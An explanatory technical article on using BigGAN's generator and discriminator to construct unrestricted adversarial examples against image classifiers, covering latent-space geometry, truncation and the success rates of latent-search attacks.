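# BigGAN as a Natural-Image Prior for Adversarial Attacks, and Its Discriminator as a Realism Constraint

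## Background: adversarial examples, generative adversarial networks and natural images

BigGAN is a neural network that takes a vector of random numbers and a category and generates a picture of something in that category. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers who study the mistakes of image classifiers search for BigGAN pictures that a classifier gets wrong. They use BigGAN so that the pictures they find resemble photographs rather than static. Some also use BigGAN's discriminator, the companion network that learned during training to tell real photographs from generated ones, to check whether the pictures are realistic.

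### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input chosen so that the target classifier (the one under attack) mislabels it but a person would label it correctly.

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

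$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Finding the smallest change to an image that makes a deep network give it a chosen wrong label is generally too hard to solve exactly, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used a numerical optimiser to approximate the solution. Changes that a person can hardly see, with an average distortion of about 0.0065, made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a set of photographs "ostrich" that it had previously classified correctly. Many such images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different images.

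Later work mostly turned the problem round. The attacker gets a fixed budget $\epsilon$ and does as much damage as possible within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found nearly every defence paper they surveyed using this version:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The choice of norm decides what counts as small. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and $\ell_0$ counts how many values changed at all. The usual method of attack is projected gradient descent: take a step that raises the loss, move the result back to the nearest point inside the budget, and repeat. *Reliable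 evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) calls it the most popular attack of its kind at that date.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a dot product to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose one unit of a network computes $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size $a$, the output moves by $\epsilon a n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The paper's best-known example fools GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.007$, which is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Research on the subject continues,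 and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the same small-norm definition.

Attacks differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. A universal attack is a single change that works on many source images; *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) uses the word in this sense. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target classifier's internals and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the classifier images and read its answers, or builds the attack on another network and hopes that it transfers.

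### What the budget leaves out

If the pixel budget $\epsilon$ is small enough, $x+\delta$ still shows whatever $x$ showed, so the original photograph's true label can be reused.

Two images that are close in pixel values look alike, but the converse does not always hold, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which a person will barely notice, although for most images the change is large in any $\ell_p$ norm. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) checked this on the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and found that after scaling, rotation and shifting, no image was within the usual budgets of its original.

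Classifiers can fail on images that have only been rotated or shifted. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, tried a grid of 775 combinations on each picture, and kept the worst. The accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier of the time fell from 76% to 31%. They also found that robustness to pixel changes did not bring robustness to rotations and shifts. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, therefore protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had reported broad protection from training on projected gradient descent, but that protection covered different ways of searching for an attack, not every change that a person would accept.

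In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how changes of pose affect Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier. They rendered 3D models of 30 kinds of object found in traffic in random poses. For the median object, the classifier was right about 3% of the time. The poses were sampled evenly across all rotations and a wide range of distances, so this figure is a poor guide to accuracy on the mix of views in ordinary photographs. Perhaps more telling, turning an object about 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right was sometimes enough to cause an error.

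Another way to change an image is to add an object, which a small pixel budget does not allow. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports that when an object was cut out of one photograph and pasted into another, there were many positions where object detectors (networks that locate and name the things in a scene) missed it entirely. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that whether a detector overlooked synthetic objects on a road depended more on where they were placed than on what they were. Both results are for detectors, so they do not give an error rate for classifiers.

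Real attackers probably don't work within such a budget either. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) describes the ideal set of permitted changes as all those that leave a human observer's label the same. This set can't be computed without a model of human vision.

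### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote the distance out of the definition. Let $o$ be an oracle, a stand-in for human judgement, which assigns a correct label to every image in its domain $\mathcal{O}$. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image

$$x \in \mathcal{O} \quad \text{with} \quad f(x) \neq o(x).$$

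Examples within a pixel budget are a special case that must also lie within $\epsilon$ of a test image that has the same true label and that $f$ classifies correctly. The wider definition includes even an ordinary photograph that the classifier happens to get wrong. The work is adversarial because somebody searches for such errors.

Song and colleagues define the domain $\mathcal{O}$ as the images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) includes any image whose class a person can recognise, realistic or not. A crude but legible drawing of a bus is therefore a valid test only under the second definition, and success rates under the two definitions measure slightly different things.

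Without the perturbation budget, the attacker must keep the image natural, or at least recognisable, and must know its true label, because there is no longer a labelled original photograph to constrain the image or supply the label. People can check both, but slowly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which every image had to be an unmistakable bird or an unmistakable bicycle. An attack counted only if all the human judges agreed on the label and the classifier confidently gave the other one. Because of the judging, each team could enter at most ten images a day. That is too slow for an optimiser that would need a judgement at each of hundreds of steps per image.

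A class-conditional generator should do both jobs automatically. Trained on photographs and given the class "bus", it should produce an image that looks like a photograph and shows a bus. Let $G(z,y)$ be the image it makes from a random vector $z$ and a class $y$. With an ideal generator, $o(G(z,y)) = y$ always holds, and every pair with $f(G(z,y)) \neq y$ is an unrestricted adversarial example. Real generators fall short of this ideal, and the search for adversarial examples can move their output further from it. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority answer as its true label.

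### The generator and the discriminator

BigGAN belongs to the family of generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks in training against each other. The generator $G$ maps a latent vector $z$, drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, to an image. The discriminator $D$ maps an image to a number between 0 and 1, high for "real" and low for "generated". In the original form, which Brock and colleagues restate, training looks for a solution of

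$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives high values to real images, and the second is large when $D$ gives low values to generated ones. Training alternates between updating $D$ to raise the sum and updating $G$ to lower it. $G$ appears only in the second term, so its updates push it towards images to which the current $D$ gives high values. The procedure never compares a generated image with a particular photograph, and $G$ learns about natural images only through the gradient of $D$. BigGAN uses the hinge loss instead, with the same opposition between the two networks.

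In a class-conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label $y$, so they become $G(z,y)$ and $D(x,y)$. The discriminator learns to distinguish real image-label pairs from generated ones. It can reject even a flawless picture of a cat labelled "bus", because the training data contain hardly any such pairs, and this pushes the generator to produce images that match their labels. Designs differ in how they use the label. Song and colleagues used a GAN with an auxiliary classifier, which learns to predict each image's label, while BigGAN turns the label into a learned vector, the class embedding, that modulates the generator's layers.

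### The manifold hypothesis

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and choosing them at random almost always produces static. Natural images seem to vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of an object, the lighting or the background. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a curved surface in pixel space that has far fewer dimensions than the space itself. Dunn and colleagues call the idea widely accepted and give it as a reason for starting an attack from a generator that already makes realistic images. It remains a hypothesis, and nobody can write down a definition of the surface or compute whether a given image lies on or near it.

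If the hypothesis is right, changing a photograph's pixels in nearly any direction moves it off the surface, into regions where the classifier had no training data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists this as one explanation for why small perturbations work. The dot-product argument of Goodfellow and colleagues does not depend on the hypothesis, and both explanations may be true.

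The generator's range, meaning every image it can output with its internal activations unaltered, is thin by construction. If $z$ has $d$ entries, then for a fixed class the range has at most $d$ dimensions, however many pixels each image has. The range therefore has the shape that the hypothesis gives to natural images, which is some reason to search there, but this does not make the range the same as the set of natural images.

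### Two scores for generated images

Researchers measure progress on GANs mainly with two metrics, both computed with an Inception classifier trained on ImageNet. One is the Inception Score, $\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\right)$, which is high when the classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. BigGAN scored 166.5 at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 233 for real photographs. The score does not penalise a lack of variety within a class, so a generator that produced only one perfect image per class would also score well.

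The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the classifier's internal features on real and generated images. It fits a Gaussian to each set of features and computes $\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$ from the two means and covariances. A lower distance is better, and a lack of variety in the generated images raises it. BigGAN's distance was 7.4, compared with 18.65 for the best earlier model.

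Brock and colleagues treat both measures as approximate and notably flawed. Neither uses human judgments of the images, which matters here because the question is where people and classifiers disagree.

### Where an attack can enter

An attacker who has a trained generator can intervene in three places:

- The generator's inputs. The attacker varies the latent vector, and possibly the class embedding, and leaves the rest of the network alone. Song and colleagues searched over latent vectors.
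- The generator's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Casper and colleagues overwrite part of them midway, and the remaining layers turn the altered numbers into an image.
- A photograph. The generator makes only a small patch, and the attacker pastes it into an ordinary picture, which Casper and colleagues also do.

An attack can use the discriminator as a penalty with its weights frozen, or keep training it alongside the generator. Casper and colleagues use a frozen discriminator from BigGAN and add a term to the attacker's loss that rises when it classifies the patch as fake. Dunn and colleagues continue training both the generator and discriminator of a BigGAN, with an extra reward for images that the target classifier gets wrong.

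## How BigGAN makes an image, and what kind of prior this gives

All three ways of attacking through BigGAN depend on how the generator uses its two inputs, the latent vector $z$ and the class $y$.

### From random numbers to a picture

The version of BigGAN that makes 128 by 128 pixel images starts from a latent vector $z$ of 120 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. A learned table maps the class, such as "bus", to an embedding $c$ of 128 numbers. The generator splits $z$ into six chunks of 20 numbers and appends $c$ to each, giving six vectors of 148 numbers.

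A linear layer multiplies the first of these vectors by a matrix to produce a 4 by 4 grid. In the main configuration, each position in the grid holds 1,536 numbers, called channels. Five residual blocks follow. Each one computes a correction, adds it to its input, and doubles the grid's height and width. Together they enlarge the grid to 128 by 128 and reduce the channels to 96. Before the last block, an attention layer lets every position use features from every other position, which helps with structure that spans the whole image. A final layer turns the 96 channels into three colour values per pixel.

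The other five vectors steer the five blocks through batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer takes the value $h$ of a channel, subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a gain and a bias. In BigGAN, the gain and bias depend on the inputs:

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \gamma = 1 + W_\gamma\,[z_i, c], \qquad \beta = W_\beta\,[z_i, c].$$

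Here $[z_i, c]$ is the block's chunk of $z$ joined to the class embedding, and $W_\gamma$ and $W_\beta$ are learned matrices. The same gain and bias apply at every position in the grid. The class and the latent vector therefore strengthen or weaken whole features across the image, and the convolutions in the blocks determine where those features appear. BigGAN shares one class embedding among all layers, whereas earlier designs learned a separate one for each, and sharing made training 37% faster.

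Brock and colleagues added the direct routes from $z$ to the later blocks, called skip connections, so that $z$ could affect features at every scale, from overall layout to fine texture. They report that this improved performance by around 4%. Each doubling of the resolution adds a block, which takes 20 more latent numbers, so $z$ has 140 numbers at 256 pixels and 160 at 512.

BigGAN-deep, a later version with four times as many layers, joins all 128 latent numbers to the class embedding and sends the resulting 256 numbers to every block, instead of splitting $z$. An attacker who edits $z$ directly can affect only the last block of the original BigGAN by changing the last 20 numbers, but any change to $z$ in BigGAN-deep affects every block.

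During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the batch of images the network is processing, so the same $z$ can give different pictures in different batches. Brock and colleagues found that this drastically changed the scores. Before sampling, they therefore run the generator about 100 times on fresh noise and store the means and variances, which makes $G(z,y)$ a fixed function.

### Truncation

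BigGAN's best samples come from latent vectors that rarely occurred in training. Brock and colleagues truncate the latent vector $z$ at a threshold of 0.5, for example, by drawing each entry as usual and redrawing any that falls outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Lowering the threshold improves individual images but makes the set less varied. As the threshold nears zero, all the images of a class approach one typical picture.

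Many generators tolerate this badly and produce images with saturated colours, because the truncated vectors differ so much from the ones in training. The remedy is a penalty on the generator's weight matrices, called orthogonal regularisation:

$$R_\beta(W) = \beta\,\|W^\top W \odot (\mathbf{1}-I)\|_F^2.$$

The entries of $W^\top W$ are dot products between pairs of filters, which are the columns of $W$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}-I$ removes the diagonal, which holds each filter's dot product with itself, so the penalty is zero when all the filters are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. (Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, set at $10^{-4}$, and is unrelated to the bias above.) The penalty is meant to make the generator smoother, so that it gives good images across the whole latent space. It raised the share of trained models that tolerated truncation from 16% to 60%.

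Brock and colleagues report the scores at four settings. Each cell below gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) followed by the Inception Score (IS, higher is better).

| Generator | No truncation | Best FID | IS matched to validation photographs | Highest IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, 128 pixels | 8.7 / 98.8 | 7.7 / 126.5 | 9.6 / 166.3 | 25 / 206 |
| BigGAN-deep, 128 pixels | 5.7 / 124.5 | 6.3 / 148.1 | 7.4 / 166.5 | 25 / 253 |
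| BigGAN-deep, 256 pixels | 6.9 / 171.4 | 7.0 / 202.6 | 8.1 / 232.5 | 27 / 317 |
| BigGAN-deep, 512 pixels | 7.5 / 152.8 | 7.7 / 181.4 | 11.5 / 241.5 | 39.7 / 298 |

For BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels, going from no truncation to the setting with the highest Inception Score raises that score from 124.5 to 253, but it also raises the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 5.7 to 25 because the images lose variety. BigGAN-deep's "best" FIDs are slightly worse than its FIDs without truncation. The gaps are small, but they suggest that truncation did not improve this model's FID.

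The score of 233 for real photographs, compared with BigGAN's headline 166.5, was measured on ImageNet's training set, which was also used to train the Inception classifier. Validation photographs, which the classifier had not seen, score 166. Brock and colleagues chose the truncation for the third column to match that score, so the match is not evidence that the generated images are as good as photographs.

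At the highest setting, BigGAN-deep's images score well above unseen photographs, probably because they are unusually easy to classify. If so, an attacker who starts from strongly truncated vectors is starting from easy images and may find fewer errors than with a more varied set.

"Truncation 0.5" also means different things in different software. TensorFlow's BigGAN demonstration notebook draws each entry of $z$ from a Gaussian cut off at ±2 and multiplies it by 0.5, so entries can be as large as 1. The released generator also takes the truncation value as a separate input. Hugging Face's *pytorch pretrained BigGAN*, a conversion of the released BigGAN-deep generators, stores batch normalisation statistics for 51 truncation values and uses the setting to choose among them. Changing the setting therefore changes the function $G$, even if $z$ stays the same. Repeating an attack exactly requires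 this setting as well as $z$ and $y$.

### Most of a Gaussian lies on a thin shell

The density of a 128-dimensional Gaussian is highest at $z=0$, where every entry takes its most likely value. Yet random draws essentially never land near that point. The density at distance $r$ from the origin falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the amount of space at that distance grows as $r^{127}$. The probability of drawing a vector of length $r$ is proportional to the product,

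$$r^{127} e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{127} \approx 11.3$. The spread around this value is only about 0.7, so nearly all draws have a norm between 9 and 14.

Truncation at 0.5 puts $z$ far inside this shell. A Gaussian entry restricted to ±0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.284, so 128 of them give a norm of $0.284 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 3.2$. An ordinary draw has all its entries within ±0.5 with probability $0.383^{128}$, or about 4 in $10^{54}$. TensorFlow's version of 0.5 truncation gives a norm near 5.0.

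The most probable latent vector, $z=0$, has about $10^{28}$ times the probability density of a typical point on the shell, but random samples almost never fall near it. In a generator that tolerates truncation, it should give a clean, generic picture of the class rather than a typical image.

### A limit on which images are possible

People who call BigGAN an image prior may mean any of three things, and each leaves the attacker a different amount of freedom.

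In its strictest form, the prior allows only images in the range of $G$. To reconstruct a picture from too few measurements, *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) likewise searches only among images that a generator can make. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that the quality of such reconstructions levels off as the number of measurements grows, presumably because the true picture is outside the range. It also describes softer versions, which allow small departures from the range or extend it by optimising the generator's intermediate layers.

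An attacker restricted to BigGAN-deep's range can vary only 256 numbers, 128 for $z$ and 128 for $c$, and so can't add arbitrary pixel noise. But the range doesn't limit the size of those numbers. It includes the image from a $z$ of norm 100, which sampling would practically never produce, and images from class embeddings that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Being in the range also doesn't guarantee that an image shows the intended class. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) warns that a highly realistic generator can give plausible but wrong reconstructions. Similarly, an image that an attacker labels "bus" can look like a good photograph of something else.

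The range must also contain some bad images, as *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) showed. Suppose the real images of a class form two clusters a distance $D$ apart, and a step of length 1 in $z$ can move the image by at most $L$. Then the latent vectors for one cluster must be at least $D/L$ away from those for the other. A Gaussian always puts some probability in this gap, and the latent vectors there produce images that belong to neither cluster. The paper also proves that if the generator's smoothness and coverage stay fixed, the share of its images that fall among real ones goes to zero as the number of clusters grows.

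The generator does best when the gap is narrow, so that the image changes very fast as $z$ crosses it. Tanielian and colleagues used this to find the bad images. For each $z$ they estimated the norm of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number, and ranked the images by it. Among 128 BigGAN samples from each of three classes, spurious images were concentrated among those with the largest norms. Discarding the samples with the largest norms worked better than truncation for varied classes such as "bubble", while truncation did particularly well on simpler ones such as "parachute".

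Giving BigGAN a class label reduces the number of unrealistic in-between images, because the generator doesn't have to pass from buses to birds within one class. An attacker who varies the class embedding continuously brings those images back. Even within a class, ordinary draws from the Gaussian, not just extreme latent vectors, sometimes produce images that fall between realistic ones.

### How likely each image is

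Drawing $z$ from the Gaussian and passing it through $G$ makes some images more common than others, which gives a second meaning of "prior". If $G$ sends different latent vectors to different images and flattens no direction completely, the density of images on the generator's surface is

$$\log p_G(G(z,y)) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(J^\top J) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the density of the latent vector. The second accounts for how much the generator stretches latent space. Where it maps a small region of latent space to a large area of images, the same probability is spread more thinly. The latent vector with the highest density therefore need not produce the image with the highest density. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes a sampling method that uses this difference. By changing one parameter, the user can shift any trained generator's samples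 towards the dense parts of its surface, where images are more typical and of higher quality, or towards the thin parts, where they are more diverse.

An attacker needs this density to estimate how often a classifier fails. Suppose someone draws 1,000 latent vectors for "bus", confirms that all the images show buses, and finds that the classifier gets 30 wrong. The classifier's error rate on BigGAN's buses is then about 3%. Optimising $z$ until the classifier fails might succeed from every starting point, but this would show only that optimisation can find errors. The 3% may not hold for photographs of buses, which may have a different mix of views and backgrounds.

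Using the full density as a penalty inside an attack would be slow, because the second term needs the Jacobian at every step. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) reports about 15 seconds to compute the Jacobians for eight images from a 256-pixel BigGAN on a fast graphics card. Computing the Jacobians alone would take many minutes over a few hundred optimisation steps.

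### A penalty on the norm of z

A cheaper option keeps only the first term. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the classifier gets closer to the error that the attacker wants, the attacker solves

$$\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(f(G(z,y))) + \lambda\|z\|^2.$$

With $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the penalty is the negative log density of $z$, up to an additive constant. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* adds a similar term and reports that it helped, and *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks* treats a norm penalty as an indirect way to impose $\|z\| \le r$. An attacker can still reach any image in the generator's range, but the penalty is larger for latent vectors far from the origin.

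The penalty is lowest at $z=0$, which is far from where samples lie. *PULSE* (2020), which enlarges low-resolution photographs by searching a generator's latent space, makes this objection and searches on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ instead, where $d$ is the number of entries in $z$. After each step it moves $z$ back to that sphere. *P-Flow* (2026), which reconstructs images from incomplete measurements, uses the same projection and reports that optimisers without it often drift into improbable regions and give blurry or unrealistic results.

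The sphere fixes only the norm. A vector with one entry of 11.3 and 127 zeros lies on the sphere, but no ordinary draw looks like that. A limit on each entry can describe random samples well and still be loose for an attack, because an optimiser can push every entry to its limit. With a limit of ±0.5, it can reach a norm of 5.7, well above the 3.2 of a random truncated vector. With a limit of ±2, it can reach 22.6, twice the norm of a normal draw.

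### Equal steps in z, unequal changes in the image

All these limits on $z$ treat its directions alike, whereas the generator responds to them very differently. For a small step $\delta$, the squared change in the image is approximately

$$\|G(z+\delta,y)-G(z,y)\|^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

The eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ are directions in latent space, and the square root of each eigenvalue is the amount of image change per unit step in that direction. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) used the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue to measure how well a generator was working. In small GANs, a high ratio was associated with poor scores and with generators leaving out some kinds of image. These generators made handwritten digits and other small pictures, so the figures don't apply to BigGAN.

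*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) analysed the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep, using LPIPS instead of pixel distance. LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features and approximates people's judgements of similarity. Across the 256 input dimensions, the eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Since the eigenvalues measure squared distance, a step in the most sensitive direction changes the image over a thousand times as much as an equal step in the least sensitive one.

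A few directions account for most of the change in BigGAN's images. Of the 128 directions in $z$, 29 account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and in the class embedding 8 of 128 do. The strongest directions in $z$ changed which way an animal's head faced, its distance and its size, while weaker ones changed the background, the shading or details that are hard to see. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* ran a smaller analysis on a BigGAN and also found zoom and sideways movement among the strongest effects. Brock and colleagues saw only a minimal drop in performance when they cut the latent vector to 32 numbers.

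A random direction mixes all the eigenvectors, so its effect is an average over the eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce show that in $n$ dimensions the variance of this average is only $2/(n+2)$ of the variance among the eigenvalues, or 1/129 for $n = 256$. Someone who tests a few random directions will therefore find that they all change the image at a similar rate, which hides the differences among the eigenvalues.

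Wang and Ponce also showed 185 people the changes. Along the weakest directions, 48.5% reported seeing any change, compared with 93.5% along the strongest, even though the steps in the strongest directions were 5 to 10 times smaller. These figures pool results from four generators, including BigGAN.

The strong directions are similar, though not identical, across BigGAN's latent space. When Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors from one point and measured their effects at another, the average correlation between those effects and the second point's own eigenvalues was 0.934 on a logarithmic scale and 0.658 on a linear scale, where the largest eigenvalues dominate. Replacing LPIPS with pixel error changed the overall scale of the eigenvalues but hardly changed which directions were strong or weak.

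An attack budget such as $\|z'-z\| \le 0.5$ therefore has no fixed visual meaning. A step of the same length can turn an animal's head or make no noticeable change. A gradient attack also favors the sensitive directions, because the gradient with respect to $z$ is the gradient with respect to the image multiplied by $J^\top$, which amplifies those directions. Other things being equal, the attack will mostly change pose, size and position, and it may miss errors that depend on subtler features.

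Better knowledge of the geometry makes searches more effective. Wang and Ponce used the eigenvectors to guide a search for latent vectors that reproduce given pictures, and the average LPIPS distance fell from 0.189 to 0.162 for ImageNet photographs and from 0.195 to 0.144 for pictures that BigGAN itself had made. Each BigGAN picture has an exact latent vector, but even the improved search didn't find it. So a failed search is weak evidence that a photograph lies outside the generator's range. Similarly, an attack that finds no errors within the range doesn't show that none exist.

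## Attacks that search the generator's inputs

The simplest way to attack through a generator is to keep its weights fixed and change only the latent vector. The attacker chooses a class, draws a random $z$, and adjusts it step by step until the target classifier mislabels the image. Song and colleagues did this in 2018 with generators much smaller than BigGAN.

### The loss, term by term

Suppose the attacker wants an image that people read as class $y_s$ and the classifier reads as $y_t$, such as a handwritten 3 that it takes for an 8. Song and colleagues draw a starting vector $z^0$ from a Gaussian and use gradient descent to minimise

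$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log f(y_t \mid G(z,y_s)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid G(z,y_s)).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the target classifier's probability for label $y$, $m$ is the number of entries in $z$, and $c$ is the GAN's auxiliary classifier. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the second and third terms.

The attack term, $-\log f$, falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. It falls by the same amount if the image has actually become an 8.

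The distance term is zero while every entry of $z$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value, and grows linearly beyond that. Song and colleagues added it because searches from different starting vectors might otherwise all end at the same image. It also keeps $z$ close to a typical Gaussian draw, with a typical norm. They set $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.1.

The label term rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still classifies as $y_s$. This helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the target classifier make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test. They set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their experiments on handwritten digits, so the label in those experiments depended only on the generator and the short distance from $z^0$.

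If the classifier still resists after a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500, the search starts again from a new $z^0$.

### What the success rates count

Because of these restarts, every image the search returns fools the target classifier. The success rate is the share of those images that most human judges gave the intended label. It doesn't count starting vectors from which the search failed to find an image that fools the classifier.

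Song and colleagues attacked three classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. The table compares their results with projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Task | Accuracy on original images | PGD success | Latent search success | Latent search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
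| Gender of faces (CelebA) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The last column shows results for a version that also adds a small, optimised pixel change to the generated image. This addition helped on house numbers but hurt on faces. The PGD figures are only a rough reference, since those attacks were untargeted and were limited in how much they could change the pixels.

The search also defeated two certified defences on handwritten digits. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no pixel change within a given limit can cause an error. With a limit of 0.1, the proofs capped the success rate of any such attack at 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Latent search reached 86.6% and 88.8%. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because they don't cover newly generated digits.

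The digit 1 lowers these averages. Only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images intended as a 1 kept their label, compared with over 80% for every other digit. Perhaps a 1 can't change much before it looks like something else.

To test realism, Song and colleagues paired attack images with real digits and asked people to pick out the synthetic one. For latent-search images made against the two certified classifiers, people were right 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For PGD images with changes large enough to match the success rate of latent search, they were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the heavily altered ones, but people could still often tell them from real digits.

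Most of the errors were also specific to the classifier under attack. Song and colleagues tested the valid images that fooled the adversarially trained digit classifier on a network of the same design with ordinary training, which classified 95.1% of them correctly. Four other classifiers scored between 77.1% and 93.7%. Adding pixel noise made the images fool the other classifiers more often in most cases, and the lowest accuracy fell to 63.0%.

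Song and colleagues offer an argument for why the search usually leaves the image's true label unchanged. A generator maps few inputs to many outputs, and a classifier does the reverse. If the derivatives of both behave like independent random numbers, a small step in $z$ should change the classifier's output more than the image. This argument gives little assurance for BigGAN, because independent derivatives with mean zero would make a generator about equally sensitive in all latent directions, and Wang and Ponce found that BigGAN's sensitivities differ enormously.

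*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) scored classifiers by the $\ell_2$ size of small latent changes that cause an error. It found these changes by gradient descent, using images of up to 128 by 128 pixels. Classifiers that resisted ordinary pixel attacks better did not resist latent changes better. The scores depend on the generator as well as the classifier, because equal steps in $z$ can change an image by very different amounts.

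### A thousand classes and a movable class embedding

Song and colleagues chose digits and gender because crowd workers could label them with little ambiguity. BigGAN generates images of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. If an attacker starts with a Norfolk terrier and tries to get it classified as a Norwich terrier, most people can't tell whether the result still shows a Norfolk terrier. The attacker can reduce this problem by choosing source and target classes that nobody would confuse, such as a terrier and a bus.

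BigGAN also has no auxiliary classifier. A second ImageNet classifier could fill that role in the label term, but classifiers share many errors. Szegedy and colleagues found that their adversarial images also fooled networks with other designs. If both classifiers misclassify a good picture of a terrier, the label term penalizes that picture, so the search would tend to miss errors common to many classifiers, which are probably the more important ones.

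Optimising the class embedding $c$ as well as $z$ creates a more basic difficulty, because the optimiser can satisfy the attack term simply by replacing the embedding for "terrier" with the one for "bus". BigGAN then generates a bus and the classifier correctly labels it "bus", but this counts as a successful attack because the intended label was "terrier".

Mixing embeddings gives less obvious failures. As $t$ increases from 0 to 1 in $c = (1-t)\,c_s + t\,c_t$, the classifier and people change their answers at different points, and people may first go through a stretch where they can't decide. An image is an adversarial example only if people still clearly place it in the source class and the classifier doesn't.

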